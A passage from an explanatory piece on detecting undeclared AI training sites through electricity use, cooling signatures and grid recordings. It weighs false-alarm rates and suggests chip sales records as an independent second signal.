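Electricity use and cooling are closer to the last row than to the row above it. A cold store uses power day and night and has condensers that stay warm before dawn, so it would trigger both tests for the same innocent reason. Cooling equipment also runs on electricity, so a warm chiller and a high electricity reading are partly measurements of the same thing. In the model by Chaudhary and colleagues, air handling and chillers account for 35% of a site's power use, and their demand follows the computers' with a delay.

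The 90% and 1% in this example are probably optimistic for current methods. Parshall tested a simple rule that flags a meter if its monthly energy use rises by at least 20% and stays high for six months. The rule wrongly flagged 17 of 804 real meters, or about 2%. It also missed an estimated 17–26% of hidden sites in buildings that used one to five times as much power as the site. The increase should be harder to see in the 235,000 larger buildings.

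Faster measurements don't necessarily solve the problem. Parshall also searched real grid recordings for the training rhythm, using a threshold meant to allow one false alarm a day on each line. Across the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States, that rate would produce about six million a month.

A better second sign would be evidence that does not depend on a building's energy use, such as an AI chip distributor's sales records. A cold store may use a lot of electricity and have warm condensers, but it has no reason to appear in those records.
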